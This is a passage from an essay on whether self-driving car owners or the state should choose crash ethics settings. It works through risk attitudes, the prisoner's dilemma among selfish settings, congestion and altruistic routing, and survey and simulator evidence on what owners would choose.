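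Autonomy can be a reason for mandatory ethics settings as well as personal ones. Santoni de Sio and Fossa, starting from a report that experts wrote for the European Commission in 2020, distinguish three kinds of autonomy on the road: control over driving decisions such as swerving or speeding, the freedom to pursue a good life by getting around, and a say in public decisions about transport. A personal ethics setting serves the first. A mandatory setting would take away some of that control but would hardly affect anybody's freedom to travel, and if citizens had a real part in choosing it, they would be exercising the third kind of autonomy. Choosing it this way would also give a say to people who never ride in such cars but have to cross the road in front of them.

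Thoma considers another argument for letting owners choose, which appeals to liberal neutrality. On this view, the state should not impose one answer to a question about which reasonable people disagree. One way to stay neutral is to let each person decide within her own sphere. This works well for religion, since one person's choice of church leaves her neighbour's alone, but less well for crash settings, because a child in the road is subject to the setting of whichever car is coming. Thoma notes that the state can also stay neutral by looking for a rule that everyone can accept from their own point of view. If individually chosen settings led to a prisoner's dilemma, owners would have a selfish reason to accept such a rule.

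### Lin's objections

Lin's main objection to the adjustable car was the moral burden it puts on the customer. The customer has to answer a question that philosophers have not been able to settle, perhaps while setting up a new car, and if a crash then happens, she has chosen the victim in advance.

Denying owners the choice can burden them too. Thoma points out that an owner is close to the harm in ways that a designer is not. She decides to use the car, her own life may be at stake, and she may see the crash and have to live with the memory. She is likely to feel responsible even if she had no control over what the car did. Thoma thinks this feeling is a considerable burden for someone who had neither control nor a sense that anyone tried to respect her judgement. Lin's objection therefore shows that having the choice is a burden, but not that owners would be better off without it. Some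 people would rather decide and others would rather not, which is a reason to let people decline the choice.

Lin's other objection concerns the options themselves. As Nyholm reports it, some people might choose their settings on the basis of racist ideologies or other wholly unacceptable outlooks. A company that offered such a setting could hardly blame the customer alone for selecting it. Millar would agree that the company should leave it out, but then somebody has to decide which options to exclude, and each exclusion is a moral judgement of the kind that Millar did not want designers to make for their customers. Because owners choose among options that someone else wrote, a defender of owner choice also needs a view on who should write them.

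Lin has suggested a principle that would remove many of the selfish options. In a press comment reproduced in Stanford CIS's *Automated cars and AI*, he says it would not be unreasonable to put a cyclist's safety above a driver's, because someone who introduces a new risk to society, such as a robot car, should perhaps bear the brunt of it. This is attractive because the car creates most of the danger to both of them. It is less clear who should bear the risk when a passenger has only hailed a driverless taxi, since the company that put the car on the road introduced the risk at least as much as she did.

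### One passenger or the whole fleet

The dispute is about whose values a car should follow, but Thoma thinks there is an earlier question about whose decision the car is making, which she calls the "moral proxy problem". The car could stand in for a low-level agent, meaning its owner or the driver it replaces, or for a high-level agent, such as a maker or regulator, who decides how thousands of cars will behave. The two kinds of agent can reach different decisions even if they agree that all lives count equally, because they face different risks.

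Someone is risk-neutral if she cares only about the average result, and risk-averse if she will accept a lower average to avoid a bad outcome. Choosing a certain £100 over a 50% chance of £300, which is worth £150 on average, is risk-averse. Thoma's main example is a computer that coordinates rescues and has one team to send to one of two accidents. At the first, the team will certainly save one person. At the second, it has a 50% chance of saving three people and otherwise will save nobody, for an average of 1.5 lives. Thoma expects that many people would choose the first accident, and she sees nothing irrational or immoral in that. If the chance of saving three falls to 34%, the second accident still has a slightly higher average, at 1.02 lives, but the certain rescue looks even more sensible.

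A regulator has to decide how the computer will handle every such call. If the calls are independent, the gamble compares with the certain rescue as follows.

| Number of calls | Lives saved by always taking the certain rescue | Average saved by always gambling | Chance that gambling saves fewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 50% |
| 10 | 10 | 15 | 17% |
| 100 | 100 | 150 | 0.04% |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,500 | practically zero |

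The cautious choice avoids an even chance of saving nobody on a single call, but over a thousand calls it gives up about 500 lives and provides almost no protection.

Thoma gives a driving version with smaller probabilities. A self-driving car in the left lane of a British dual carriageway is approaching a person stumbling at the roadside, while a car carrying two people comes up from behind in the right lane. If the self-driving car stays in its lane, it has a 0.3% chance of killing the person at the roadside. If it changes lanes, it has a 0.1% chance of causing a crash that kills the two people in the other car. Its own passenger is safe either way. Changing lanes has the lower expected number of deaths (0.002 against 0.003), but Thoma thinks many drivers would stay in their lane to rule out killing two people. If a fleet met this situation 100,000 times, staying would kill about 300 people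 and changing lanes about 200, with only a 0.7% chance that changing lanes would kill more than 250.

This differs from the fishing families' problem, where every family would have been better off under a common rule. Here the events are independent, and a risk-averse owner gains nothing when a regulator makes her car risk-neutral. Her car just takes a gamble she would have refused. Thoma concludes that the conflict between the two perspectives is real, and that designers must either build cars that act for their owners and will almost certainly kill more people, or build cars that act for the regulator and make choices that conflict with people's considered judgement, in an area where individuals used to decide for themselves.

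But in the lane-change case, the fleet's perspective has a better claim than Thoma allows. The passenger is in no danger, so her caution concerns only how risk is distributed among three strangers. Someone equally likely to be any of the three would have a 0.1% chance of dying if the car stayed in its lane and a 0.067% chance if it changed lanes. Dying alone is also no better for the victim than dying with someone else. A motorist who never walked anywhere would still prefer the car to stay in its lane, but that is an ordinary conflict between motorists and pedestrians, which the passenger has no special standing to settle.

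When only the owner stands to gain or lose, her attitude to risk should decide the choice. Suppose 10,000 people each have an AI assistant negotiating one refund, and each assistant accepts a guaranteed £100 rather than a 50% chance of £300. Together the owners give up about £500,000 on average, but nobody has grounds to complain, because each is entitled to prefer certainty about her own money.

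An assistant complicates this because it may make the same kind of choice for one owner repeatedly. After 100 such refunds, the cautious owner has £10,000, while an owner whose assistant always gambled has £15,000 on average and, as with the rescues, only a 0.04% chance of having less than the cautious one. An owner who faces many such choices is therefore in the same position as the regulator. A cautious setting may suit her when next month's rent depends on the outcome, but it will cost her a lot if it also governs a year of small disputes. Thoma suggests that designers who don't know an owner's attitude to risk might adopt the most cautious of the reasonable ones. That seems right for a rare and serious decision, but expensive when small decisions are frequent.

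A single dial does not capture everything an owner might want to choose. The ethical knob's formula multiplies each harm by its probability, so it is risk-neutral at every setting and cannot satisfy a driver who wants above all to avoid killing two people at once. Thoma argues that if owners should choose how the car weighs lives because reasonable people disagree about it, they should also choose how it treats risk, since reasonable people disagree about that too.

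The two perspectives also make it harder to divide the blame. Many writers hold that designers and users are jointly responsible for what an autonomous machine does. Thoma objects that anyone who must answer for a decision has a claim to have it framed from her own position, and that designers and users cannot both have this in cases like the lane change. It would be unfair to blame the designers for the hundred extra deaths if they were faithfully following their customers' cautious preferences, and equally unfair to blame an owner when her car, following a rule made for the whole fleet, changes lanes and kills two people.

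## Why individually chosen settings could leave everyone worse off

Millar defends owner choice by asking what an owner is entitled to decide. Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller asked a different question, whether owners would like the result. They concluded that free choice would put every owner at greater risk, including those who set their cars to protect themselves, so even a thoroughly selfish person has reason to want a common rule. Pan (2022), in *Autonomous cars*, a slide presentation of their paper, and the passages that Bracanović quotes from it give the argument in roughly this order:

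1. People disagree about what a car should do when someone must die, and neither the government nor the carmakers have the moral authority to settle it. Letting each owner decide looks like the fair solution.
2. Before accepting it, a person should ask how it would turn out for her. She will travel for years among strangers who also choose settings, and in a crash she could be in the car that chooses or in the one it hits.
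3. If every owner chose the setting that minimises deaths, traffic would be as safe as possible for everyone.
4. An owner who expects exactly this of everybody else still does better to have her own car put her life first.
5. Owners with moral scruples would begin with the harm-minimising setting. Sooner or later they would realise that selfish owners were taking advantage of them, and they would switch too.
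6. No car would then sacrifice its passenger to save a larger number. More people would die, and each owner's own risk would be higher than if all had kept the harm-minimising setting.
7. No owner can prevent this by choosing differently, so the state has to prescribe one setting for all. Gogoll and Müller put its content in a maxim: "Minimize the harm for all people affected!"

They considered leaving the matter to an industry standard, but carmakers worldwide would struggle to agree on one, especially one their customers disliked.

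Gogoll and Müller conclude that the common rule serves each person's considered interest, meaning her interest as she would judge it before knowing where she will be sitting when a crash comes. At the moment of the crash, a passenger whose death would save three others would prefer a selfish car. But Gogoll and Müller argue that she would have been wise to give up that option years earlier, provided everyone else did too.

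### One against three

In an example from Pan's slides, three people ride in two cars, and each is equally likely to be in any seat. Cars that minimise harm sacrifice the person riding alone, so one person dies. Selfish cars lead to 1.5 expected deaths, which follows if the pair are as likely to die as the person riding alone. Each person's chance of dying in such a crash is therefore one in three under a common rule of minimising harm and one in two without it.

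The individual owner's choice is clearer in a slightly larger crash. Suppose a person riding alone meets three people in other cars, and only the lone rider's car can change the outcome. Its rider dies if it swerves, and the other three die if it carries on. The owner, whom Gogoll and Müller call Johanna, is equally likely to be in any of the four seats. If p is her chance of being the lone rider in such a crash in a given year, her chance of being one of the three is 3p.

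When all cars are impartial, Johanna dies only if she is the lone rider, so her yearly risk is p. If she alone switches to a selfish setting, her car saves her when she rides alone and the other cars still spare her when she is one of the three, so her risk is 0. When all cars are selfish, she is safe alone but dies whenever she is one of the three, so her risk is 3p. If hers is the only impartial car, she dies in either position, and her risk is 4p.

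| Johanna's setting | Everyone else impartial | Everyone else selfish |
|---|---|---|
| Impartial | p | 4p |
| Selfish | 0 | 3p |

The selfish setting lowers Johanna's risk by p in both columns, so it is better for her whatever other people do. The same reasoning applies to everyone, so they all move from the top left of the table to the bottom right, where each person's risk is three times as high. If p is one in a million, Johanna's yearly risk rises from one in a million to three in a million because she and everyone else chose the selfish setting, hoping to cut their own risk to zero.

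The table also shows that the lone rider's car spares the three as long as its altruism weight is above one-third. If a passenger set the ethical knob to 0.6, which counts her own life one and a half times as much as a stranger's, her car would still spare them. The dilemma comes from strongly selfish settings, and a mild preference for oneself matters only when the harms on each side are closer to equal.

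### Would scrupulous owners switch?

Not all owners would choose the selfish setting at first, so the argument that individual choice could leave everyone worse off depends heavily on the claim that the others would follow. Each owner's risk from other people's cars rises with the proportion of owners who have chosen the selfish setting.

| Selfish owners | Risk of an impartial owner | Risk of a selfish owner | Deaths per crash |
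|---|---|---|---|
| None | p | 0 | 1 |
| One-third | 2p | p | 1.67 |
| Two-thirds | 3p | 2p | 2.33 |
| All | 4p | 3p | 3 |

An impartial owner's risk is higher by p than her selfish neighbour's. As more owners choose the selfish setting, she faces more danger, but the difference stays at p because the added danger comes from other people's cars and she can't reduce it by changing her own setting. If she chose the impartial setting because she didn't want to kill three strangers to save herself, that reason is as good as it was before, because the choice between their lives and hers hasn't changed.

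So exploitation alone gives her no new selfish reason to switch. She would need another motive, such as resentment at being the only one who makes the sacrifice, or the belief that she owes restraint only to people who show it. Many people do think this way, as do some of those in Ao and Wu's model.

How far the switching goes then depends on how many selfish owners each person will tolerate. Suppose that out of every 100 owners, 10 are selfish whatever happens, 15 switch to selfish settings once more than 5% of owners are selfish, 30 switch once more than 20% are, and 45 never switch. The first 10 lead the 15 to switch, the resulting 25 lead the 30 to switch, and the process stops at 55. An impartial owner now has a risk of 2.65p and a selfish one 1.65p, so all 100 are worse off than if every car had been impartial, even though 45 never switched. But if the group of 30 had tolerated up to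 30% selfish owners, the process would have stopped at 25. The selfish owners would then have had a risk of only 0.75p, which is lower than under the common rule, by shifting risk onto other people.

Gogoll and Müller predict a world in which nobody is ready to sacrifice themselves for the greater number, but their argument doesn't require everyone to be selfish. In this example, everyone is worse off once more than a third of owners are selfish. Below a third, the problem is ordinary free-riding.

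### What has to be true

Selfish settings can leave everyone worse off only if they kill more people than they save. In a crash with one person on each side, both certain to die if the other is saved, the death toll is the same whichever one the car protects. Selfish and impartial settings also lead to the same action when the car that can act has more people in it than the other side. The dilemma comes only from crashes in which protecting the passengers does greater expected harm to others. A harm-minimising rule would give people a reason to avoid being in the smaller group, and Gogoll and Müller wondered whether it would encourage car-sharing, since a full car is less likely to be sacrificed. They also mention that people might pay others to ride with them, but think this very unlikely to matter.

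A second requirement is that everyone be about as likely to end up in one position as in another. An article in the research magazine ERCIM News argues that this is more or less true of traffic, since the same person may be a pedestrian in the morning, a cyclist during the day and a passenger in a driverless cab in the evening. But some people nearly always travel the same way. A salesman who drives alone all day might have a chance of 4p of being the lone rider and 2p of being among the three. His yearly risk would be 4p with impartial cars and 2p with selfish ones, so he is better off if everybody is selfish, and Gogoll and Müller's appeal to his interest fails. One could still ask him which rule he would choose if he didn't know his own travelling habits, but that would appeal to his sense of fairness rather than his interest.

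Johanna must also be able to choose in private. If other cars could read her setting and refuse to sacrifice their riders for her, she would lose some protection by being selfish. Such retaliation is currently difficult because crashes involve strangers who will probably never meet again. Selfishness benefits owners only if their individual settings are hidden, yet scrupulous owners will feel exploited only if they know that many others are selfish. Both conditions can hold if sales figures or crash investigations reveal the overall proportion of selfish settings.

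The dilemma arises only if owners care mainly about themselves. By choosing the impartial setting, Johanna adds p to her own risk and removes 3p from other people's. If a stranger's death matters to her more than a third as much as her own, she will choose that setting whatever the others do, and if most owners feel that way there is no dilemma. Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan found in *The Social Dilemma of Autonomous Vehicles* that people approve of cars that sacrifice their passengers for the greater good but would rather ride in ones that don't. Gogoll and Müller themselves treated such survey data as weak confirmation, because what a person thinks is right can differ from what she wants as a law for everyone.

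Generosity is also unusually hard when it means certain death. Suppose instead that swerving gives the lone rider a 10% risk of dying. The impartial setting then adds 0.1p to Johanna's own risk but still cuts the risk to others by 3p, so she will choose it if she cares even one-thirtieth as much about a stranger's death as about her own. Consistent with this, Krügel found in a representative German survey that people would accept some risk to themselves for the benefit of other road users, suggesting that the dilemma "may lessen in a context of risk". But if all owners still chose selfishly, everyone's risk would be thirty times what it would be under the impartial setting, compared with three times when swerving meant certain death.

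Finally, such crashes may not happen often enough to matter. Keeling (2019), in *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, calls one sceptical position the "Not Going to Happen Argument" and rejects it. How often the crashes happen affects whether the problem deserves a law, but it has less effect on the dilemma itself. If p is tiny, Johanna gains very little by being selfish and loses very little when everyone is, but the proportions in the table stay the same.

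That depends on how people would react to the law. Suppose, with invented figures, that human drivers face a yearly risk of death of 100 in a million, that self-driving cars cut this to 20, and that crashes of the kind Johanna worries about add 1 under an impartial rule and 3 under selfish settings. The impartial rule would then save two lives per million people each year. But if it led more than about 2.5% of people to keep driving themselves, at a risk of 100 rather than 21, it would cause more deaths than it prevented. The working paper *Autonomous Vehicles* models this trade-off using game theory, and in its model the best level of passenger protection depends on how much safer the cars are, how much drivers care about others and how reluctant they are to adopt the cars. Pan's slides attribute about 93% of American crashes to human error, so the safety advantage could be large, and if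 dilemmas are rare, even a modest loss of buyers could outweigh the gain from a better rule.

### People with no setting to choose

The outcome is different if the three riders in Johanna's crash are instead pedestrians who never travel by car. They survive when all cars are impartial but die in every such crash when all cars are selfish. Because they have no setting of their own, they can't protect themselves by choosing a selfish one, and they can't offer to choose an impartial one in return for car owners doing the same.

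The earlier result reverses for owners who never walk. Their risk is p if all cars are impartial and 0 if all are selfish, so they are better off when every car is selfish, while pedestrians bear the harm. This is a conflict of interest between two groups, and showing owners the table will not persuade them to give up their selfish settings.

Most owners sometimes walk, so other people's selfish settings can endanger them too. When a car's lone occupant is in conflict with three pedestrians, an owner prefers impartial cars if she is more likely to be one of the pedestrians than the occupant. Someone who walks to work and drives at weekends may well prefer them, while someone who drives everywhere won't. Children are affected only as pedestrians or passengers, not as owners.

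In a footnote, Gogoll and Müller ask whether "all people affected" should include pedestrians or only people in vehicles. They present this as one of several details to work out, but the answer determines how far the argument from self-interest applies. They can tell owners that protecting each other is in their own interest. To include pedestrians, they need a different premise, such as that a pedestrian's life counts equally. Anyone who accepts that premise can argue for an impartial rule without appealing to the prisoner's dilemma.

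Many of the debate's best-known cases involve pedestrians. The child in Millar's tunnel case, for example, has no car. In Lin's chapter *Why Ethics Matters for Autonomous Cars*, a robotic car waiting at an intersection for some children to cross detects a pickup truck coming up from behind. If the car could save its passenger by moving out of the way, leaving the children in the truck's path, a selfish setting would make it do so. The children's parents might share an interest in a common rule if they drive, but the children are not parties to any bargain among owners.

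### Why owners can't just agree

If owners understand this, they could try to agree on impartial settings without the state. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Social Impact of Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Chremos, Beaver and Malikopoulos, 2020) studies how similar agreements fare as the number of people grows. Travellers in its model choose between an automated car and other transport, such as a train or bicycle, rather than between ethics settings, and those who go by car harm others through congestion and pollution. The problem has the same structure as the one Gogoll and Müller describe, but with many players instead of two.

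Everybody gets a benefit c from travelling. Those who go by car get an extra benefit d from comfort and privacy, and each of them causes a total harm e that all n travellers share equally. A traveller who goes by car gains d and suffers only e/n from the harm she causes, so her net gain is d − e/n however many others go by car. Chremos and colleagues set e equal to d + 1. If everyone goes by car, each person ends up with c + d − e = c − 1, compared with c if nobody does.

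In the illustration with 25 travellers, d is about 2.28. A traveller who switches to the car gains 2.15 after bearing her share of the harm, but she causes 3.28 of harm in total. Those who stay out of cars are better off than if everybody drove only when at least 18 of the 25 stay out.

The prisoner's dilemma here follows directly from making e larger than d, so the proof is no evidence that real traffic is one. Their results about ways out of the dilemma are more useful. They first suppose that travellers care about both the size of their payoff and how it compares with the average. Cooperation can then last, but only if at least half of the travellers take part, and everyone going by car is still an equilibrium.

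Chremos and colleagues next let self-interested travellers negotiate to set up a body that would enforce restraint. Each traveller decides whether to join the talks, knowing that she could stay away and still benefit from the others' agreement. With d at about 2, three travellers all join. With four, each joins with a probability of one-third, and with ten the probability is 8%. The chance that a large enough group reaches an agreement is 24% for six travellers and practically zero for ten. They prove that as the number of travellers grows, the gain from forming the smallest worthwhile group shrinks towards nothing compared with the gain from staying outside it.

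Four fishing families might therefore manage by themselves, but millions of car owners would not if they are as self-interested as the model's travellers. This supports Gogoll and Müller's call for the state to step in.

### A dilemma on every trip

Crashes are rare, but cars choose a route on every trip, and each car's route affects how long other people's trips take. The economist Arthur Pigou described the standard example in 1920. Two roads lead from a suburb to a station. The wide road always takes one hour. The narrow road is shorter but gets congested, and it takes x hours when a share x of the cars use it.

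A selfish car takes the narrow road, because that road never takes more than an hour and takes less if any car stays off it. When all cars are selfish, they all take the narrow road and each trip lasts the full hour. If half of them took the wide road instead, the others would arrive in 30 minutes and the average trip would take 45 minutes, which is the lowest possible average.

An altruistic car, with an altruism weight of 1, also counts the delay it causes to others. Each extra car on the narrow road delays each of the others there by a tiny amount, and these delays add up to x hours. Adding the car's own travel time of x gives 2x, so an altruistic car takes the narrow road only if fewer than half of all cars are on it. Suppose that 80% of cars are selfish and 20% are altruistic. The selfish cars all take the narrow road, so a trip there takes 0.8 hours. An altruistic car counts this as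 1.6 hours, so it takes the wide road, where the trip takes 1 hour. The average time is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.84 hours, and each altruist's trip takes 12 minutes longer than a selfish driver's.

| Altruistic cars | Selfish car's time | Altruistic car's time | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | – | 1.00 |
| 20% | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.84 |
| 40% | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.76 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.75 |

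The altruists are no worse off than if everyone were selfish, since their trips would take an hour either way, but all the time they save goes to the selfish. Each altruist can also see that her own trip would be faster if she switched, and the more altruists there are, the more time she would save. The temptation to switch is therefore strongest when the roads are working well, whereas in Johanna's crash it was the same however many others gave in.

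Partial concern for others helps a lot if it is widespread. If every car had an altruism weight of only a quarter, the narrow road would fill to 80% and the average trip would take 0.84 hours, the same as with one full altruist in five. If cars took turns, each using the wide road every other day, every owner would average 45 minutes. Even purely selfish owners would have good reason to agree to this, but each would have just as much reason to cheat once the others had agreed.

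Varga (2017), in *Game Theory Models for the Verification of the Collective Behaviour*, reports that when travel times rise linearly with traffic, selfish routing makes total travel time at most four-thirds of the best possible. Pigou's example reaches that limit, with a total of 1 under selfish routing and 0.75 at best. Varga also notes that human drivers are sometimes altruistic out of habit or mood, while an autonomous car always follows the preferences its designers gave it, so a car set to be selfish would lose this occasional altruism.

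### When altruists make traffic worse

Brown (2020), in *Partial Altruism is Worse than Complete Selfishness in Nonatomic Congestion Games*, shows that every additional unselfish car helps on parallel roads open to everyone, as in the two-road example, but may not help when some drivers lack access to some of the roads. The worst cases can occur with only three roads.

Suppose road A always takes one hour, road B takes 2x hours, where x is the fraction of all cars that use it, and road C always takes a minute less than two hours. Half of the cars can use A or B, and the other half can use B or C. If all cars have selfish settings, the first half take A, the second half take B, and everyone needs an hour. If the second half instead have altruistic settings, these add the hour of delay that each car on B causes others to its own hour of travel. The total is two hours, so the altruistic cars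 take C. Selfish cars then move from A to B until B takes an hour again. The selfish cars still need an hour, the altruistic cars need almost two, and the average has risen from one hour to almost an hour and a half.

Altruists wrongly assume that a place they give up will stay empty. According to Brown, on networks of this general type where travel times rise in a straight line, partial altruism can raise the total to at most one and a half times what it would be if every car were selfish. This worst case requires an even split between altruistic and selfish cars. The possible harm shrinks as either group approaches the whole population, so a few altruists can't do much damage, and a population of only altruists always finds the best traffic pattern.

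*Altruism Improves Congestion in Series-Parallel Nonatomic Congestion Games* (Hill and Brown, 2024) identifies when increasing the number of altruistic drivers is guaranteed not to worsen congestion. Every driver must be able to use every road, and no part of the network can produce Braess's paradox, in which opening a new road slows everyone down. Real cities are unlikely to meet both conditions everywhere, so experiments are needed to find out what happens there.

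In *Collective Autonomous Vehicle Routing Needs Social Awareness for Coexistence with Human Drivers*, Psarou, Rams and colleagues (2026) simulated traffic on the street networks of Ingolstadt in Germany and Provins in France. In the Ingolstadt experiment, 1,035 human drivers settled into their routes over 300 simulated days. Then automated cars replaced 40% of them and learned their own routes over 10,000 more days. Each automated car tried to keep its travel time short. In some runs, it also counted a fraction of the delay it caused others, and this fraction works as an altruism weight.

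When the automated cars were selfish (a weight of 0), they were 3.74% faster than the drivers they had replaced, and the remaining human drivers became 1.66% slower. With a weight of 0.1, the human drivers slowed by only 1.06%, and the automated cars' gain rose slightly, to 3.79%. Gogoll and Müller would expect this pattern, since a little restraint by all the automated cars left them no worse off. But the automated cars' extra gain of 0.05 percentage points is far smaller than the variation between repeated runs, which was about 0.7 points. The benefit to the human drivers is much better established.

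Doubling the altruism weight to 0.2 helped human drivers by another 0.1 points, but the automated cars lost 1.3 points and traffic as a whole was slower than at 0.1. Brown's results suggest one possible reason, that altruistic cars were sharing the roads with drivers who weren't altruistic. Another is that hundreds of cars were learning at once from noisy signals. The experiments don't separate the two.

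Psarou and colleagues also gave the weight of 0.1 to only a tenth of the automated cars, choosing those whose routes affected traffic most. These cars ended up 0.18% slower than before automation, while the selfish majority became 4.21% faster. But the chosen cars were unusual to begin with, and the gap was much smaller when a random tenth had the same weight. Those cars became 3.45% faster and the selfish cars 3.78% faster. For a typical car, then, the selfish setting gave an advantage of about a third of a percentage point, or six seconds on a half-hour trip.

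The human drivers in these simulations could not adapt, because Psarou and colleagues kept their habits fixed once the automated cars arrived. Real drivers would look for new routes, but like pedestrians, they would still have no setting to adjust.

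## What owners say they want and what they would choose

The argument that individual choice leaves everyone worse off holds only if many owners are selfish, which in Johanna's crash means more than a third of owners. Researchers have used surveys, a driving simulator and games played for money to try to find out what owners would choose.

### The car people would buy

Bonnefon and colleagues ran their six online surveys between June and November 2015, paying Americans 25 cents each to take part through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks. In the first survey, 76% of 182 respondents thought it more moral for a self-driving car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. They also rated the most moral way to program such cars, from 0 (protect the passenger at all costs) to 100 (minimise casualties), and the median answer was 85. In the second survey,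 only 23% approved of sacrificing the passenger to save a single pedestrian, but approval rose with the number of pedestrians.

In the third survey, 259 respondents imagined riding with another person, such as a family member, and most still thought the sacrifice moral. But when they rated how likely they were to buy a car that would sacrifice them and their relative to minimise casualties, the median was 19 out of 100. A car that protected its passengers, even if that killed 10 or 20 pedestrians, got a median of 50. In the fourth survey, people divided 100 points among several ways of programming the car. They did this three times, for how moral each program was, how comfortable they were with other people's cars having it, and how likely they were to buy it. The program that would kill its own passenger to save ten people got a median of 50 points for morality, 50 for other people's cars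 and 33 for likelihood of buying.

This is roughly the pattern needed for Gogoll and Müller's prisoner's dilemma, but it is less extreme than they predicted. The self-sacrificing program kept two-thirds of its points when respondents thought about their own purchase. Selfishness is not the only possible explanation for the larger drop in the third survey, because respondents were protecting a relative as well as themselves. The motive does not change the outcome for pedestrians, but a parent who chooses a protective car for a child's sake may choose differently when travelling alone.

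It is also unclear from the answers how many owners would choose a selfish setting, because respondents rated two extreme cars and could not ask for anything between them. A passenger who sets the ethical knob to 0.9 values her own life as much as the lives of nine strangers, so her car would still sacrifice her to save ten pedestrians. Someone who wanted a setting of 0.95 would be right to reject the impartial car in the survey, but someone who wanted 0.75 and was thinking of smaller crashes might reject it too, even though the two settings would cause very different numbers of deaths.

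Respondents disliked the idea of a law too. In the fifth survey, 376 people considered whether the state should enforce such sacrifices. They were more willing to impose them on algorithms than on human drivers, but average agreement stayed below the midpoint of the scale in every scenario, even when the sacrifice would save ten lives. In the sixth survey, the median likelihood of buying a self-driving car was 59 without a law requiring the cars to minimise casualties and 21 with one.

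That last figure does not fit well with Gogoll and Müller's expectation that owners will accept an impartial car once everybody else has to have one. The regulated car did hardly better than the 19 that the impartial car scored in the third survey. The comparison is rough because the two surveys used different people and scenarios. It may also understate what people would accept, because the scenarios put respondents inside the car that might sacrifice them and never on the road in front of somebody else's. Respondents may therefore have considered the risk that a common rule poses to them as passengers without weighing it against the protection they would get from other people's cars, as Gogoll and Müller's argument asks them to do. Bonnefon and colleagues also warned that the gap between what people want and what they would choose reflected public feeling at the very start of a new issue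 and might not last.

### One life for another

Millar's poll on the tunnel problem put a single child in front of the car. Open Roboethics' *If a death by an autonomous car is unavoidable, who should die?* reports that 64% of respondents said the car should go straight and kill the child, and 36% said it should swerve and kill the respondent. Nearly half found the question easy, including 47% of those who would go straight and 51% of those who would swerve. Millar had argued that people would answer differently because the question is personal, and these results look more like confident disagreement than confusion.

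The 64% figure is weak evidence for a race to selfish settings, because saving the passenger in this scenario does not increase the number of deaths. Many of these readers might swerve to save five children.

The same readers preferred to let the passenger decide rather than lawmakers. Nobody aged 45 or over chose lawmakers, but so many respondents were young that this group must have been small. People who want to decide won't necessarily choose selfishly. More than a third of these readers would have given up their own lives, and some of those who wanted the choice may have wanted it so that they could do so.

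### Behind a simulated wheel

People may act differently when a crash is coming than when they fill in a questionnaire. Bergmann, Schlicht and colleagues (2018), in *Autonomous Vehicles Require Socio-Political Acceptance*, put 189 people in Germany into a virtual-reality car that travelled at a constant 36 kilometres an hour. The drivers could only choose between two lanes, and had four seconds to decide. The screen went black just before any collision. The researchers told the drivers, truthfully, that nobody could see their decisions, to discourage them from choosing what would look good to others.

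In one set of trials, the car was on a mountain road with a group of people in one lane and a chasm in the other. Each driver faced every group size from two to seven, in random order. The last column of the table below applies the knob's rule to these choices. Under that rule, if death is certain on both sides, a driver steers into the chasm when the altruism weight times the number of people in the road is more than 1.

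| People in the road | Drivers who chose the chasm | Altruism weight that leads to this choice |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 52% | above 1/2 |
| 3 | 57% | above 1/3 |
| 4 | 63% | above 1/4 |
| 5 to 7 | about 70% | above 1/5 to 1/7 |

Bergmann and colleagues had not expected so much self-sacrifice. Of the drivers, 39% always chose the chasm, 20% never did, and 17% switched from saving themselves to saving the group once it was large enough. The remaining 24% fitted none of these patterns exactly. Self-interest still had a clear effect, since drivers hit a single stranger rather than a larger group in 95% of trials when they were safe either way.

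The figures for three people can be applied to Johanna's crash, with the large assumption that people would choose settings the same way they drove. If 43% of owners had cars that let the three die, a selfish owner's yearly risk would be about 1.3p and an impartial owner's about 2.3p, compared with p for everybody under a common rule. The expected number of deaths per crash would be about 1.9, compared with 1 if all cars were impartial and 3 if all were selfish. Individual choice could therefore leave every owner worse off even if most people would sacrifice themselves, though far less so than Gogoll and Müller feared.

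It is doubtful that people would choose settings the way they drove in the simulation. Steering into a virtual chasm put no one in danger, and the drivers were 24 on average. About two-thirds of the people tested took part at Osnabrück University. The drivers were also alone in the car, whereas a buyer chooses for years of journeys, some with children in the back. Bonnefon and colleagues' buyers may have been answering a question about a purchase for a household, and these drivers one about a stranger in front of the car.

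Unlike a single answer, the simulator can show whether a person's choices follow a rule, and most people's did. Bergmann and colleagues calculate that only about 5% of individual choices broke the three patterns, and they attribute these to ordinary error. Most of these drivers were therefore behaving as if they had an altruism weight, even if none of them could have named it, and a fixed setting would represent them fairly well.

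### Deciding in advance

There was reason to expect that people would be more selfish when they chose in advance, through a machine. People who act through another person, such as managers who send a consultant to dismiss staff, tend to care less about fairness, partly because the intermediary takes some of the blame.

de Melo, Marsella and Gratch (2018), in *Social decisions and fairness change when people's interests are represented*, tested whether software has the same effect. One of their tasks was the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide some money and the other accepts or rejects the proposal. Rejection leaves both with nothing. People who programmed an agent to play for them made fairer choices than people who played directly. But people also treated an agent that represented someone else less fairly than they treated a person. If everybody used an agent, both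 effects would operate at once, and it isn't obvious which would win.

De Melo and colleagues think that programming favours fairness because it forces people to write a rule for every situation. Someone who has to decide about all possible offers at once looks for a consistent principle, and an equal split is the obvious one. Economists see a similar effect when they ask participants to commit in advance to a response to each possible offer. In the prisoner's dilemma, however, one such study found no difference between advance commitment and direct play.

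The same three researchers then tested a social dilemma with cars. The USC Institute for Creative Technologies' *Programming Autonomous Machines Ahead of Time Promotes Selfless Decision Making* (2019) reports that 1,225 volunteers took part over several experiments. In the first, 96 Americans each played with three others and chose whether to run the air conditioning in their stopped car, which kept them comfortable but wasted energy at everybody's expense. Half decided on the spot in each of ten rounds, and half programmed the car beforehand. According to Pacific Standard's *Will Autonomous Vehicles Make Us Better People?*, those who programmed the car turned the air conditioning off significantly more often, whether or not they described themselves as selfish. In a later experiment, the effect did not depend on whether the other players were cooperative or competitive. The researchers think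 a small immediate reward matters less to people when they are planning than when they are hot. *The Influence of Automation and Culture on Human Cooperation* also reports that programming a car in advance produced more cooperation than direct play.

These experiments come closer to Gogoll and Müller's argument than the surveys do, because participants face a dilemma and program a response to it. They are evidence against the idea that letting people choose settings makes them more selfish. But they show only that programmers cooperated more than drivers, so a large minority of programmers could still have been selfish. Giving up cool air is also a much smaller sacrifice than giving up one's life, so the results apply better to routes, gaps between cars and charging times than to crashes.

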